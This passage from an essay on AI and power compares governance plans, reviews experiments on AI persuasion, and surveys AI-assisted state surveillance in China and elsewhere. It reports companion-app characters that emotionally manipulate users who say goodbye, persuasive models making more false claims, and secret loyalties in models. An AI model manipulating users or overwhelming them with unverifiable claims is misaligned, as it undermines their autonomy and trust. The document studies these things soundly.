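In a later post (Econlib, 2008), Caplan gave a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand, though he admitted that this involved guesswork. Someone could reach a far smaller number for an AI tyranny by assuming a 10% chance that an AI gives its owner a decisive edge, a 3% chance that a totalitarian state owns it, and a 1% chance that the state can then stay in power for ever. Multiplying these gives about one in 33,000. Raising the last guess to 50% gives about one in 670. Such estimates depend mostly on how permanent a person expects control by AI to be.

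The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, adds that nobody could "vote with their feet" against a world government, because there would be nowhere else to go. Millions of East Germans escaped their government by moving to the West before it built a wall to stop them.

A treaty doesn't have to create a world government, however. International inspectors already visit chemical plants to enforce the ban on chemical weapons, and the countries they visit remain independent. An agreement to halt superintelligence could work similarly. Caplan's argument is a much stronger objection to the Multinational AGI Consortium, because a body with the world's only superintelligence could probably overrule any of its members, regardless of its charter.

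### The plans compared

This table sets these plans beside public control over AI and wide diffusion.

| Plan | Who holds power | Abuse it makes harder | Abuse it invites | Enforcement it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A few supervised companies | Executives and their regulators | Theft, and misuse by criminals | Secret loyalties, and officials misusing early access | Inspectors with legal powers, and strict security |
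| One national project | The government that runs it | Corner-cutting by rival companies | A coup by the government's own leader | Courts and a legislature with their own access to the AI |
| One international project | Member states, or whoever controls the staff | A race between countries | A world government that nobody can leave or remove | A worldwide ban on rival projects |
| A halt | Those who hold power today, with today's AI | Seizing power with superintelligence | Secret projects, and inspectors who exceed their powers | A treaty, chip tracking and probably limits on research |
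| Public control | Voters, legislators and courts | Companies' unaccountable power over users | Majorities imposing their way of life | Regulators, rights of appeal and constitutional limits |
| Wide diffusion | Anyone with a model and enough computers | Monopoly, and withdrawal of access | Attacks by individuals, and surveillance by states | Little for today's models, but a treaty for superintelligence |

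Some of these plans are compatible. A country could let people download today's models, regulate Mara's insurer, and still join a halt on superintelligence. The plans conflict over the most capable systems, because sharing them widely, reserving them for one project and refusing to build them are mutually exclusive. For those systems, every plan requires strong enforcement, even Dickens's gradual one.

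### Where policy stands

American policy is closest to the plan for a few supervised companies, though the supervision is very light. On 29 September 2026 Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* names the signatories as the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The heads of Microsoft and the chip maker AMD attended the meeting but didn't sign.

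The accord is one page long and sets out four layers of control. Each company should monitor what its models can do and whether they are aligned. An internal team should check that this monitoring works, an independent outside auditor should check it again, and a committee of independent directors should receive the reports and see that problems are fixed. Trump called the accord "morally binding". It isn't legally enforceable, but its text allows for some of it to become law later. Trump also said he was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety.

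Much depends on the auditors. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord doesn't establish a common government-appointed auditor or specify a single way of testing. The companies will meet regularly to agree on standards, so they will help to write the tests used to inspect them. The accord also has no law behind it like the one that governs financial audits. Public companies hire their own financial auditors too, but the law tells them what their accounts must contain and punishes them for lying.

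The accord also covers only some of the dangers. Under it, companies are asked to watch for cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and to make sure that their models don't break into computer systems unintentionally. That doesn't cover a break-in that a chief executive intended or a president ordered. An auditor might notice a secret loyalty while checking whether a model was aligned, but secret loyalties aren't on the accord's list of risks. The accord doesn't limit what the government may do with early access to a model either.

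International plans have even less support in Washington. According to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026), Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, rejected global governance of AI in a February speech, favouring national "AI sovereignty" instead. Both the consortium and a lasting halt would need the United States to accept limits set with other countries. For now, the companies' own boards are the main check on how they develop their most capable systems.

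## How far AI changes what people believe and do

What those boards allow matters more if AI is good at changing what people believe and do. Amodei expects powerful AI to be able to brainwash many or most people, while Doctorow thinks technology companies have always exaggerated their influence over what people think. In recent years researchers have tested AI's influence on roughly 100,000 volunteers, mostly by having them chat with a model set up to persuade them.

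Opinions and actions need to be measured separately. Suppose one of the haulage owner's drivers rates his agreement with scrapping the road charge at 40 out of 100, and at 50 after a month of reading the staff app. He may still not bother to vote. Mara now walks to work, perhaps without changing her opinion of walking. Behavioural management is about what people do, yet most experiments on AI have measured opinions, because it is easier to ask someone to rate his agreement on a screen than to check whether he voted.

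### What ordinary nudges achieve

Governments were trying to influence people cheaply long before chatbots, and their results give a baseline. DellaVigna and Linos (2022), in *RCTs to Scale*, collected all the trials run by two of the largest "nudge units" in the United States, which test nudges for public bodies. The 126 trials covered 23 million people, and the average nudge raised take-up of whatever it promoted by 1.4 percentage points. In a sample of nudge trials from academic journals, the average was 8.7 points.

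DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap to selective publication, which small trials make worse. For example, suppose a nudge really raises take-up by 1.4 points, and twenty teams each test it in a trial so small that only a result above 6 points would count as statistically significant. Most teams would find nothing they could publish. One or two would get a lucky result of 7 or 8 points, and a journal would publish it. Anyone who read only the journals would then think the nudge works at least four times as well as it does.

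Researchers disagree about how much of the effect is left after correcting for this. Koralus cites some who found no remaining evidence that nudges work. The government trials suggest that this goes too far, because DellaVigna and Linos included every trial the two units ran, successful or not, and still found an average effect clearly above zero. But the effect was small, and smaller than many experts had expected. In predictions collected for the 2020 version of the paper, most forecasters overestimated the effect of the government nudges, though people who ran nudges for a living were almost exactly right. *Scaling Nudges* (2025) describes inconsistent results between trials across the field, and smaller effects at scale than people had hoped for.

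An effect of 1.4 percentage points changes what 14,000 people in a million do, which can easily justify the cost of rewording a letter, but it would be no use to somebody who needed one particular person to comply.

### Ten minutes with a chatbot

Election campaigns have also struggled to persuade people. In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, Vargiu and Nai (2025) put the effect of political advertising on people's votes at less than one percentage point. They were commenting on two sets of experiments, published in December 2025, in which AI had a considerably larger effect. David Rand, a senior author of both, told Scientific American that the findings go against the usual view that it is extremely hard to change people's minds about politics.

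Lin and colleagues had more than 2,300 Americans exchange three rounds of messages with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential election. The model was told to be polite, stick to facts and tailor its case to the person's stated preferences. Vargiu and Nai report that the conversations raised support for the model's candidate by around 2–3 points on a scale from 0 to 100, and that roughly a third of the effect remained a month later. According to Science in Poland, the pro-Trump model moved likely Harris voters 2.3 points towards Trump, and the pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris.

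The effect was nearly three times as strong in Canada, where more than 1,500 voters took part in the week before the April 2025 election. The effect fell by more than half when the model couldn't use facts. Opinions on a Massachusetts proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs moved by more than ten points. Most Americans had been hearing about Trump for a decade and had probably thought much less about psychedelics, so their opinions on psychedelics may have been easier to change.

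People can move on this scale without changing their vote. Someone whose support for Trump rises from 20 to 23, for example, will almost certainly still vote against him. The participants also heard only one side. However, they knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), so the effect didn't depend on hiding this from them.

The other set of experiments was far larger. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and the average version of the AI moved opinion by 9.4 points compared with people who had no such conversation. The researchers varied the models to find out what made them persuasive:

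| Change to the AI | Extra effect on opinion, in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times more computing in the model's initial training | 1.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, with different later training by OpenAI | 3.5 |
| Open-weight models choosing each reply for its predicted effect | 2.3 |
| An instruction to argue with facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Information about the person | 0.4 |

The researchers trained a second model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how persuasive a reply would be. At every turn, the chatbot drafted at least twelve replies and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This raised the effect of a small open-weight model from about 6 points to about 9, matching a version of GPT-4o, a far larger model. Anyone with modest equipment could therefore run a fairly persuasive chatbot, and restricting access to the best models wouldn't prevent this.

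The result for personal information is the most surprising, given how much Sætra and Mills, among others, fear messages that aim at an individual's weak points. Hackenburg and colleagues tried three ways of tailoring the argument, and none added as much as one point. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also found that customised messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. (They found no clear advantage for interactive messages either. On this the two studies conflict, since Hackenburg and colleagues found conversation 41–52% more persuasive than a written message, and their sample was large enough to make that convincing.)

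But the models in the British experiments were given only each person's opening view, a few sentences explaining it, and at most nine facts such as age and party. Mara's insurer has a year of data on her movements and has seen how she reacts to dozens of prompts. The experiments show that a little personal data adds little to the persuasiveness of a political argument. They didn't test whether a lot of data would help, or whether personal data would help more with getting her to go for a walk.

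### The cost in accuracy

Models were more persuasive when they offered more facts, but they were also wrong more often. Hackenburg and colleagues used an AI model to check 466,769 claims and compared its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers. Overall, 81% of the claims were rated accurate. When the newer version of GPT-4o was told to argue with facts, 62% of its claims were rated accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers estimated that an AI with every setting chosen for persuasion would move opinion by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 points among people who had disagreed at the start, but that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

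False claims don't seem to make a model more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it said more false things but persuaded no more people. In Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, Rand said, "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth". A model told to produce many facts may make false claims because it runs short of true ones. This is mildly reassuring, because an honest developer could probably remove the falsehoods without losing much persuasion, though a dishonest one has no reason to try.

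With GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained after a month, close to the third that Lin and colleagues found.

### AI against champion debaters

Neither set of experiments shows that AI is better at this than a person would be. To find out, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, held a contest. Volunteers in Britain rated a policy, chatted by text for a median of 14 minutes, then rated it again. Nobody told them whether their partner was a person or an AI. The 56 debaters in the contest included four world champions. They chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for a £1,000 prize. Across all its opponents, the AI's lead was clear:

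| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary volunteers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| The best from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The researchers then coached 43 of the debaters for eight hours, letting them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The coached debaters wrote longer messages and made 54% more checkable claims, but their gain in persuasion was small enough to be due to chance, and they still finished 4.1 points behind the AI.

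Slowing the AI down worked much better. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. When the researchers made the AI write short messages and wait about a minute and a half before sending each one, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. It also made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37.

AI's advantage here seems to come from knowing more and writing faster than a human opponent. That is less sinister than brainwashing, but it is still a problem for anyone who thinks persuading people with reasons leaves them free. Thirty-seven claims in a quarter of an hour is one every 24 seconds, and nobody can examine reasons at that rate. The volunteers also couldn't tell which claims were false. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether they felt their partner had made things up.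 An apparently open argument can therefore deceive people, even if nobody intended it to.

The contest was in writing and between strangers, which gave the AI an advantage. Canvassers normally talk to people face to face, and people may trust a brief comment from a friend more than a long list of facts from a stranger.

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues went back to the volunteers. Among the 2,782 who rated the policies again, five to ten months after their conversations, AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The estimate for AI is also uncertain, plausibly anywhere from 0.4 to 3.3. Still, roughly a seventh of AI's effect remained. If people had lost 60% of it every month, as they did in the first month of the earlier experiments, about a ten-thousandth would have been left after ten months.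 Perhaps most of a change like this fades quickly and a small part is permanent.

### From opinions to actions

People who have been persuaded of a view may still not act on it. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI could persuade people to sign petitions. They used eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Their 14,779 British participants chatted with an AI for about seven minutes. To sign, a participant had to open a separate website, enter a name and email address, and agree to receive updates from the campaign.

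The AI raised the share of people who signed the petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, compared with people who had chatted with it about something neutral. In the first experiment, people also gave about 8p more of a bonus to the organisation behind the petition. The effects on signing are large compared with the 1.4 points of a government nudge, but participants were paid for seven minutes of attention, while a nudge is usually something like a line in a letter.

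The versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that got the most people to sign a petition. Factual arguments were among the best ways to raise support for a petition but the worst of eight strategies for collecting signatures, at 16.2 points. Getting people to plan when and how they would act did better, at 21.2, and a mixture of all the methods did best, at 23.7. Hackenburg and colleagues found no correlation between a version's effect on opinions and its effect on signing. They compared only fifteen versions in one experiment and eight in the other, so they can't rule out a moderate correlation, but their results are strong enough to show that a change in opinion shouldn't be used to forecast behaviour.

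Opinions changed mostly among people who hadn't supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did. Facts might therefore win over the drivers who like the road charge, but to get drivers who already agree with him to a public meeting, the haulage owner would do better to ask them which bus they plan to catch.

In the last part of the contest with human persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues hired 18 canvassers from a British firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children over seven years. The canvassers competed with an AI for donations to the same charity from 2,888 volunteers, who could each give away any part of a £1 bonus. Canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6p and the AI increased it by 21.3p, more than three times as much. But people part easily with £1 they have just been given, and the canvassers had to type their appeals. When the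 volunteers got another £1 about four and a half months later, the researchers did not detect that those who had talked with the AI gave any more than the others.

### Steering without arguments

All these methods present people with arguments. An algorithm can also change behaviour by learning which rewards a person responds to, as Mara's insurer does with her premium. *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan, 2020) demonstrated this on a small scale before chatbots were in wide use. The researchers used records of people making choices in simple games to train a neural network that could predict a player's next choice from her earlier choices and what she had won. A second algorithm practised against this simulated player, learning by trial and error how to produce a target behaviour. It then played against real people.

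In a hypothetical game, similar to ones used in experiments, a player presses a left or right button a hundred times, and some presses win a coin. The algorithm is designed to get her to press left, but it has to put the same number of coins behind each button. It can place both buttons' coins on turns when it expects her to press left, so that she collects the left-hand coins and misses the right-hand ones. As far as she can tell, the left button pays better, and she presses it more and more. She has no false belief about anything she has seen, and nobody has offered her a reason to press left.

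Dezfouli and colleagues had to change their button game to fetch the reward settings before every choice, because the algorithm was deciding them during play. The algorithm succeeded in this game and in two others, one about holding back a response and one about dealing with another person. But these games were very simple, and the algorithm controlled every reward in them. Mara's insurer controls her premium and the order of her lunches, but not whether she enjoys the choir.

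Companion apps, which offer an AI character as a friend or partner, have somewhat more control over what a user experiences while using them. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied how these characters respond when a user says goodbye. They had GPT-4o play users and say goodbye 200 times on each of six apps. On five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies were manipulative overall, with rates ranging from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. Some characters complained that the user was leaving too soon, some pleaded, and some claimed to have a secret to share. The sixth app, Flourish, which a public benefit corporation runs for people's wellbeing, gave no manipulative replies, so the manipulation depends on how an app is designed.

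In one experiment, 1,161 American adults chatted for fifteen minutes with an AI character called Jessie and then said goodbye. On average, they stayed another 16 seconds if Jessie wished them a peaceful day, 42 seconds if she pleaded with them, and 98 seconds if she said she wanted to tell them one more thing before they went. They stayed out of curiosity or, in some cases, to reply in anger, rather than because they were enjoying themselves. Three-quarters of those who kept writing repeated that they were leaving.

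When a chatbot's manipulative reply to a goodbye keeps someone talking, it changes their behaviour without changing their mind, so a survey of opinions would miss the effect. The effect is also very small. People said goodbye in about 12% of the conversations in two datasets that De Freitas and colleagues examined. If 37% of those goodbyes met with manipulation, and it kept people for an extra 44 seconds (the average of the five tactics tested), the gain would be only about two seconds per conversation. A user would never notice this, but a company with 100 million conversations a day would gain some 55,000 hours of attention daily. It might lose some of that time, because in another experiment the same tactics made people more inclined to give up the app and to speak badly of it.

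### Reach, effect and persistence

In elections too, the number of people an AI campaign changes is roughly the population, times the share it reaches, times the share of those reached who change, times the share of those changes that last. Suppose a country has ten million voters, and three of every hundred who talk to the AI change their vote, which is a generous reading of a 3-point change in support. Suppose also that only one in three of those changes lasts the month until the election.

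| Campaign | Share of voters reached | Share of change that lasts | Net votes changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot that people have to seek out | 2% | One-third | 2,000 |
| An assistant that most people use every day | 60% | One-third | 60,000 |
| The same assistant, repeating its case up to the election | 60% | All | 180,000 |
| The same again, with an equally good rival reaching half as many people | 60%, against 30% | All | 90,000 |

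Reach makes the biggest difference here. The second campaign's result is thirty times the first's, an increase that even a much better argument could hardly produce. Hackenburg and colleagues likewise point out that the number of people who see a piece of online content varies far more than its persuasiveness. We can't learn much about reach from experiments, because they pay people to take part, and most voters wouldn't choose to spend fourteen minutes discussing rail policy with a chatbot. However, hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week for other reasons, and political campaigns now reportedly use AI to hold conversations with voters by text message.

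In the second campaign, 60,000 people switching sides would shift the gap between two candidates by 120,000 votes, or 1.2% of the electorate. That is enough to decide a close election but not a lopsided one.

The last campaign in the table has a rival, but none of these experiments included one. If both sides had equally good AI and reached the same people, their effects might largely cancel out, and each side would have to keep paying for AI because the other did. Voters might end up better informed, or just worn out by claims from both sides they couldn't check. Cheap persuasion could also help a small charity compete with a rich opponent.

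Rivals don't cancel out if they depend on the same supplier. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that a company whose model both sides use could influence the contest by deciding which positions the model will argue for. An assistant that served 60% of voters would also have no equal to oppose it, so even someone who agrees with Doctorow about mind control has a reason to worry about monopoly. Vargiu and Nai expect that campaign rules will probably have to require disclosure when people are talking to an AI. People may have a right to know, but knowing probably won't protect them much. Lin's volunteers knew they were talking to an AI and changed their minds anyway, and Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated didn't make them less persuasive.

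### Could anyone keep it up?

Sustained control would mean holding people's opinions or behaviour in place for years, and no experiment has tried that. A single conversation isn't enough, because most of its effect is gone within months. It is not known whether continued conversations would be enough.

Suppose each conversation with an AI moves a person by 10 points, and 40% of any change survives each month. With one conversation a month, they would be 10 points from their original view after the first, 14 after the second and 15.6 after the third, with a limit of about 17. With one a week, at the same rate of fading, the total would climb past 50, enough to turn a firm opponent into a supporter. But this assumes that the fiftieth conversation works as well as the first. It probably wouldn't, because the AI would run out of new facts and the person might tire of the subject. Hackenburg and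 colleagues leave the question of whether repeated conversations add up to future research. This unknown matters more for the question of control than how AI compares with a champion debater.

Better models may not increase these effects quickly. If the trend that Hackenburg and colleagues found continues, using a hundred times more computing in training would add about 3 points to the effect of a conversation. Developers gained slightly more than that just by changing the later stage of GPT-4o's training, so models could also become more persuasive that way, or through methods nobody has tried. Nothing in the results so far looks like the start of the brainwashing Amodei described. But those results come from conversations of ten or fifteen minutes with strangers, and he was writing about a system that has learned about someone over years.

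The experiments probably exaggerate AI's influence in ordinary campaigns, much as early studies exaggerated the effect of nudges. Selective publication is less of a concern than it was with nudges, because the largest AI experiments had very large samples and the researchers registered most of their plans in advance. But the volunteers were attentive because they were being paid, and they heard no opposing arguments. The experiments may understate the influence AI would give a government that controls the news and the only available assistant. Such a government could reach the public, repeat its message every day and face no rivals. However, it would have gained that control through censorship and force, and would need both to keep it.

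Persuasion would still leave a ruler with many opponents. When AI competed with debaters and other human persuaders, 48% of those who began by opposing a policy supported it immediately after talking with the AI. No group of human persuaders won over more than 34%. That result would be useful to an election campaign, but a ruler who can't tolerate opposition would still have to deal with the other 52%, along with anyone whose new opinion didn't last. He would need some other way to identify them.

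## What AI surveillance has achieved for states

A ruler can use surveillance to find the opponents he can't persuade. China's police have been trying to do this with computers for more than twenty years, and researchers have measured some of the results.

### How the Chinese systems work

China's Ministry of Public Security proposed a national police network, the Golden Shield Project, in 1998. *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu, 2020) describes its first phase, which some areas finished in 2005. This phase connected databases of residents to a list of people the police considered a threat to stability, and put identity-card scanners in hotels, internet cafés and stations. If someone listed for petitioning the authorities booked a train ticket to Beijing, the system alerted the local police, who sent officers to stop her. This takes no AI, because the computer only has to match identity numbers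 across two lists.

The second phase added street cameras and, later, face recognition. The software finds a face in a picture, converts it into a set of numbers, and compares that set with others computed from photographs in a database. It reports a match if two sets are similar enough. Whoever sets that threshold also determines how many matches will be wrong. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) reports that in August 2018 a city police department in Heilongjiang Province ordered a system that had to cover at least 30 million people.

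Estimates of the number of surveillance cameras in China vary. One industry count gave about 416 million at the end of 2019, slightly over half the world's total, and by August 2023 a figure of more than 700 million was circulating online. Most of the footage was useless unless somebody knew where to look. In 2026 local governments began installing cameras and software that can interpret a scene and let an officer search recordings by typing a description. This is close to what Patel imagined for the United States.

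The harshest system operates in Xinjiang, the north-western region that is home to most of China's Uyghurs, a largely Muslim minority. Police there use the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), which, according to *From Democracies to Autocracies*, combines biometric, medical and location data with people's digital communications, household utility records and databases of second-hand cars. Officials also add reports, for example that someone has given money to a mosque. Some of the region's surveillance cameras use software designed to pick out Uyghurs.

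Yet investigators found that the part of the platform that selects people for detention uses simple rules rather than a trained model. Such a rule could, for example, flag every household that used more than a certain amount of electricity. Bertram feared that smart devices would reveal a family hidden in a basement. This rule might find them with an ordinary meter, but it would also flag anyone who had bought a heater.

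This surveillance still takes a lot of people. *Under Watchful Eyes*, from the American research council SSRC, lists the jobs involved, including "grid officers", each responsible for a few streets or buildings, and officers who watch former prisoners and people who have protested. Deng, Demes and Chen, in *Xi Jinping's Surveillance State*, describe 2012 to 2020 as a period when digital technology merged with grassroots organisations. During the pandemic, phone codes showed whether a person's health and travel history allowed her to move about. Chen and Zhan (2025), in *The Social Foundation of Digital Control*, studied four communities in that period and found that control still depended on grassroots work. China has therefore eased its shortage of watchers but still relies on them.

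### There is no single social credit score

In China, "social credit" is a name for many separate schemes. Many people outside the country believe that the government gives every citizen a score, which rises with good behaviour and falls with bad, but no such national score exists. Courts keep blacklists of people who have defied a judgment, often by not paying a debt, and bar them from buying plane and high-speed train tickets. Regulators keep records of firms that break the rules. Some cities have tried points schemes, in which residents could gain points by volunteering and lose them for traffic offences. The payment company Ant ran an optional score of its own, Sesame Credit. *From Democracies to Autocracies* misleadingly describes social credit, in passing, as a single system for scoring behaviour.

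The real schemes can still be oppressive. Local governments have used them against journalists and protesters. A person barred from buying train tickets will find it hard to reach a demonstration in the capital. But a blacklist penalises particular acts after they happen. Unlike Mara's assistant, it doesn't adjust what someone sees from hour to hour.

### Protests, purchases and the weather

*AI-tocracy* is the best evidence on whether face recognition helps a government keep order. Beraja and colleagues collected 9,267 reports of protests, demands and threats in China from 2014 to 2020, along with nearly three million government purchasing contracts from 2013 to 2019. They picked out the contracts in which police and other security agencies bought from face-recognition companies, and matched them with unrest in each prefecture, a unit of local government that usually includes a city and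 the surrounding countryside.

Security agencies bought more AI surveillance after unrest. When a prefecture had about 18 more episodes of unrest than usual in one quarter, a large increase, its agencies signed roughly 0.7 more contracts in the next. They also bought more high-resolution cameras. Purchases rose only slightly just before unrest and much more just after, so the police seem to have been reacting to it.

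This could still be a coincidence. A fast-growing city might have both more protests and more money for technology. Beraja and colleagues therefore looked for unrest whose timing had nothing to do with a city's budget, and they found it by using the weather. Suppose anger about some issue brings people onto the streets in many cities on the same day, but a thunderstorm keeps them at home in one. That city has less unrest for a reason that has nothing to do with its wealth or its police. Using 18 weather measurements and whether there was unrest elsewhere in China that day, they predicted how much unrest each prefecture would have, then checked whether this predicted part led to purchases. It did, and the estimated effect was larger, at about 1.2 or 1.3 contracts for the same increase in unrest. (Bad weather can also hurt a local economy, but the result held when they allowed for local income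 and government revenue.)

To test whether face recognition reduces unrest, Beraja and colleagues compared how much unrest increased in different prefectures when the weather favoured protest. Simply comparing places with more and less face recognition would have been misleading, because troubled places buy more of it. Where security agencies had previously bought more face recognition, by one standard deviation (a common measure of how widely a quantity varies), the increase was about a quarter smaller. Where they had also bought more cameras, it was smaller by at least half. Cameras alone made no clear difference.

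Prefectures chose whether to buy AI, and those that bought it may have cracked down in other ways too. Beraja and colleagues tested several such explanations. AI bought by hospitals, schools and banks had no clear effect on unrest, so the result doesn't just reflect a modern or well-run local government. The result also remained when they accounted for earlier unrest or police hiring. These checks make a causal effect likely, but in the main estimate the reduction could plausibly be anything from almost nothing to a half. The records of unrest also come from news reports, so any prefectures that got better at keeping protests out of the news would look calmer than they were.

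Beraja and colleagues don't think AI is the main reason for China's political stability. But they found that police departments hired fewer officers in the year after buying AI surveillance, and that more of the new recruits worked at desks, which fits the argument that AI replaces human watchers. The purchases also helped the industry. Two years after winning its first security contract in a place with recent unrest, a company had produced about 49% more software, including products for ordinary businesses, and such companies became three times as likely to start exporting. Spending on repression therefore helped pay for better technology, some of which other governments could buy.

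### More arrests and less welfare

*Gradual Disempowerment* argued that states look after their people partly because they depend on them. Xu's work tests a similar idea about welfare. A dictator doesn't know who opposes him, because his opponents have reason to hide it. If he can't pick out the few who would organise an uprising, he can spend money on everyone, so that the moderately discontented stay at home and the organisers have nobody to lead. Once surveillance identifies the organisers, arresting them is cheaper than spending on everyone, and he has less reason to keep everyone else happy.

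Xu used the uneven progress of the Golden Shield Project to test this. About 40 prefectures had finished the first phase by 2005, and about 280 finished later. If spending on police, prosecutors and courts had been rising in parallel in the two groups, and a gap opened once the first group had its system, the system probably caused the gap. Spending did rise faster in the prefectures that finished early, by 4% to 12% depending on the method.

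Welfare spending still grew in counties with the system, but more slowly than elsewhere. In one comparison, each county with the system spent about 29 million yuan a year more on security than it otherwise would have, 31 million less on welfare and 10 million less on agriculture. Education spending didn't clearly change. The savings exceeded the extra security spending, so the counties weren't simply moving money between budgets.

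For the second phase, Xu counted political prisoners. Counties that tried the new camera systems arrested about 0.1 more activists a year than the others. The average for all counties was 0.13, so arrests nearly doubled. The gap had closed by 2017, perhaps because the police had already arrested most of the activists or because the rest had learned to hide, but the data are not enough to tell which.

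The prefectures that finished early may have had unusually keen police. Xu got similar results after trying to correct for such differences, but the lists of prisoners came from human rights groups and must be incomplete. The data also end in 2017, and much of the early system was ordinary database software, so the findings are limited evidence about AI. But they also suggest that a government doesn't need much AI to gain from surveillance.

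### Six systems in six places

*From Democracies to Autocracies* reaches a similar conclusion by comparing systems under different kinds of government. It follows six of them from the first proposal to current use:

| System | Where | Official purpose | What enabled abuse or error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flock Safety number-plate cameras | United States | Solving crimes | Vague search records, and private owners with few rules |
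| Live facial recognition vans | United Kingdom | Finding suspects | Wide police discretion and a patchwork of guidance |
| SlimmeCheck | Amsterdam | Detecting welfare fraud | More false flags for foreign applicants |
| Lavender | Gaza, by Israel's army | Identifying militants | Loose definitions and hurried human checks |
| IJOP | Xinjiang | Public security | Merged records and arbitrary signs of guilt |
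| Sfera | Moscow | Paying metro fares by face | Police access to a public service, exempt from privacy law |

Authorities repeatedly reuse records that people gave for another purpose, exempt the security services from the rules, and rely on human checks that busy staff skip. Sfera's official purpose was to speed up fare payments, but by 2022 police had used it to detain 141 Moscow residents for taking part in protests. They also arrested some former protesters just before public holidays, when nobody had yet planned a demonstration. Israel's army says analysts check that Lavender's targets comply with international law. Investigative journalists reported that analysts sometimes spent 20 seconds checking that a target was male, although the system was wrong about 10% of the time.

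Surveillance can be abused without central control, as it has been with Flock's cameras. Flock, a private company, sells them to police forces, businesses and homeowners' associations, and they operate in more than 6,000 American cities. Police officers can search far beyond their own towns. They have to record a reason, but investigators found that many of the reasons were too vague to audit. *From Democracies to Autocracies* cites a 2025 report by the news site 404 Media that a Texas officer had searched cameras across the country for a woman who had had an abortion. Local police also share data informally with federal agencies, which gets round state laws that restrict it. Flock can't detect such misuse, and no single authority can switch the network off.

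A centralised system like IJOP lets the people in charge act without anyone to stop them. Dividing power may not be enough to protect liberty, however, because responsibility in a fragmented system is spread among so many people that each can blame another.

But the study doesn't show that the type of government makes no difference. SlimmeCheck is the only one of the six systems that a government has formally scrapped. Amsterdam's officials tested it, let outsiders examine it, and dropped it when it did worse than the method it was meant to replace. Nobody in Xinjiang could have forced the police to do that. The study also focused on features that enable abuse and left those that prevent it for later work. Its six cases were selected from systems with enough public documentation, so they can't show how common such abuse is.

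### Three million false flags

Even a very accurate test makes many mistakes when a government applies it to everyone. Suppose a government wants to find 30,000 people in a country of 300 million, using a test that correctly classifies 99% of the targets and 99% of everyone else. The test flags 29,700 targets, but it also flags 1% of the other 299,970,000 people, or about 3 million, so only about one flag in a hundred is correct.

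A second test of the same quality would leave about 29,400 targets and 30,000 innocent people, but only if its mistakes were unrelated to the first test's. They are often related. For example, a baker may look suspicious on both tests because his job makes him use a lot of electricity and go out at three in the morning.

The police could check the flags themselves. Spending an hour on each would occupy about 1,700 officers for a year, which a large state could easily provide. Spending a week on each would occupy nearly 70,000, about three-quarters of the Stasi's full-time staff. Quick checks work well for face recognition, because an officer can usually tell whether a person matches a photograph. They are much less useful when the software flags someone as disloyal, because there may be no document or witness that could prove the flag wrong.

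A repressive state may not mind accusing innocent people, because fear deters others. In the same example, the test flags 1% of loyal people and 99% of opponents, so joining the opposition raises a person's risk of being flagged from 1% to 99%, even though 99 out of every 100 people on the list are innocent. Such a list can therefore frighten a whole population even if it is almost worthless as evidence against any one person. The punishment does not have to be prison. Xu describes how the Venezuelan government under Hugo Chávez gave officials software that listed several million voters who had tried to remove him from office. After the list came out, those voters' earnings fell by 5%.

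Fear works less well if the test is bad at telling opponents from loyal people. If it flagged 30% of loyal people and 50% of opponents, obedience would offer little protection, and some people might decide they had nothing to lose. Xu cites research showing that indiscriminate repression deters people less than targeted repression and can provoke mass protest and damage the economy. The authorities in Xinjiang used crude rules and mass detention anyway, but they aimed them at a minority, so most people elsewhere in China probably still felt safe.

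### Stopping protests and directing daily life

Most of this evidence is about opposition to the government. A protest is a fairly easy target because it is rare, public and usually dependent on a few organisers. If the police stop them at a railway station, thousands of other people may never learn that a protest was planned. Directing daily life would mean influencing what hundreds of millions of people do in private, many times a day, including people who don't oppose the government.

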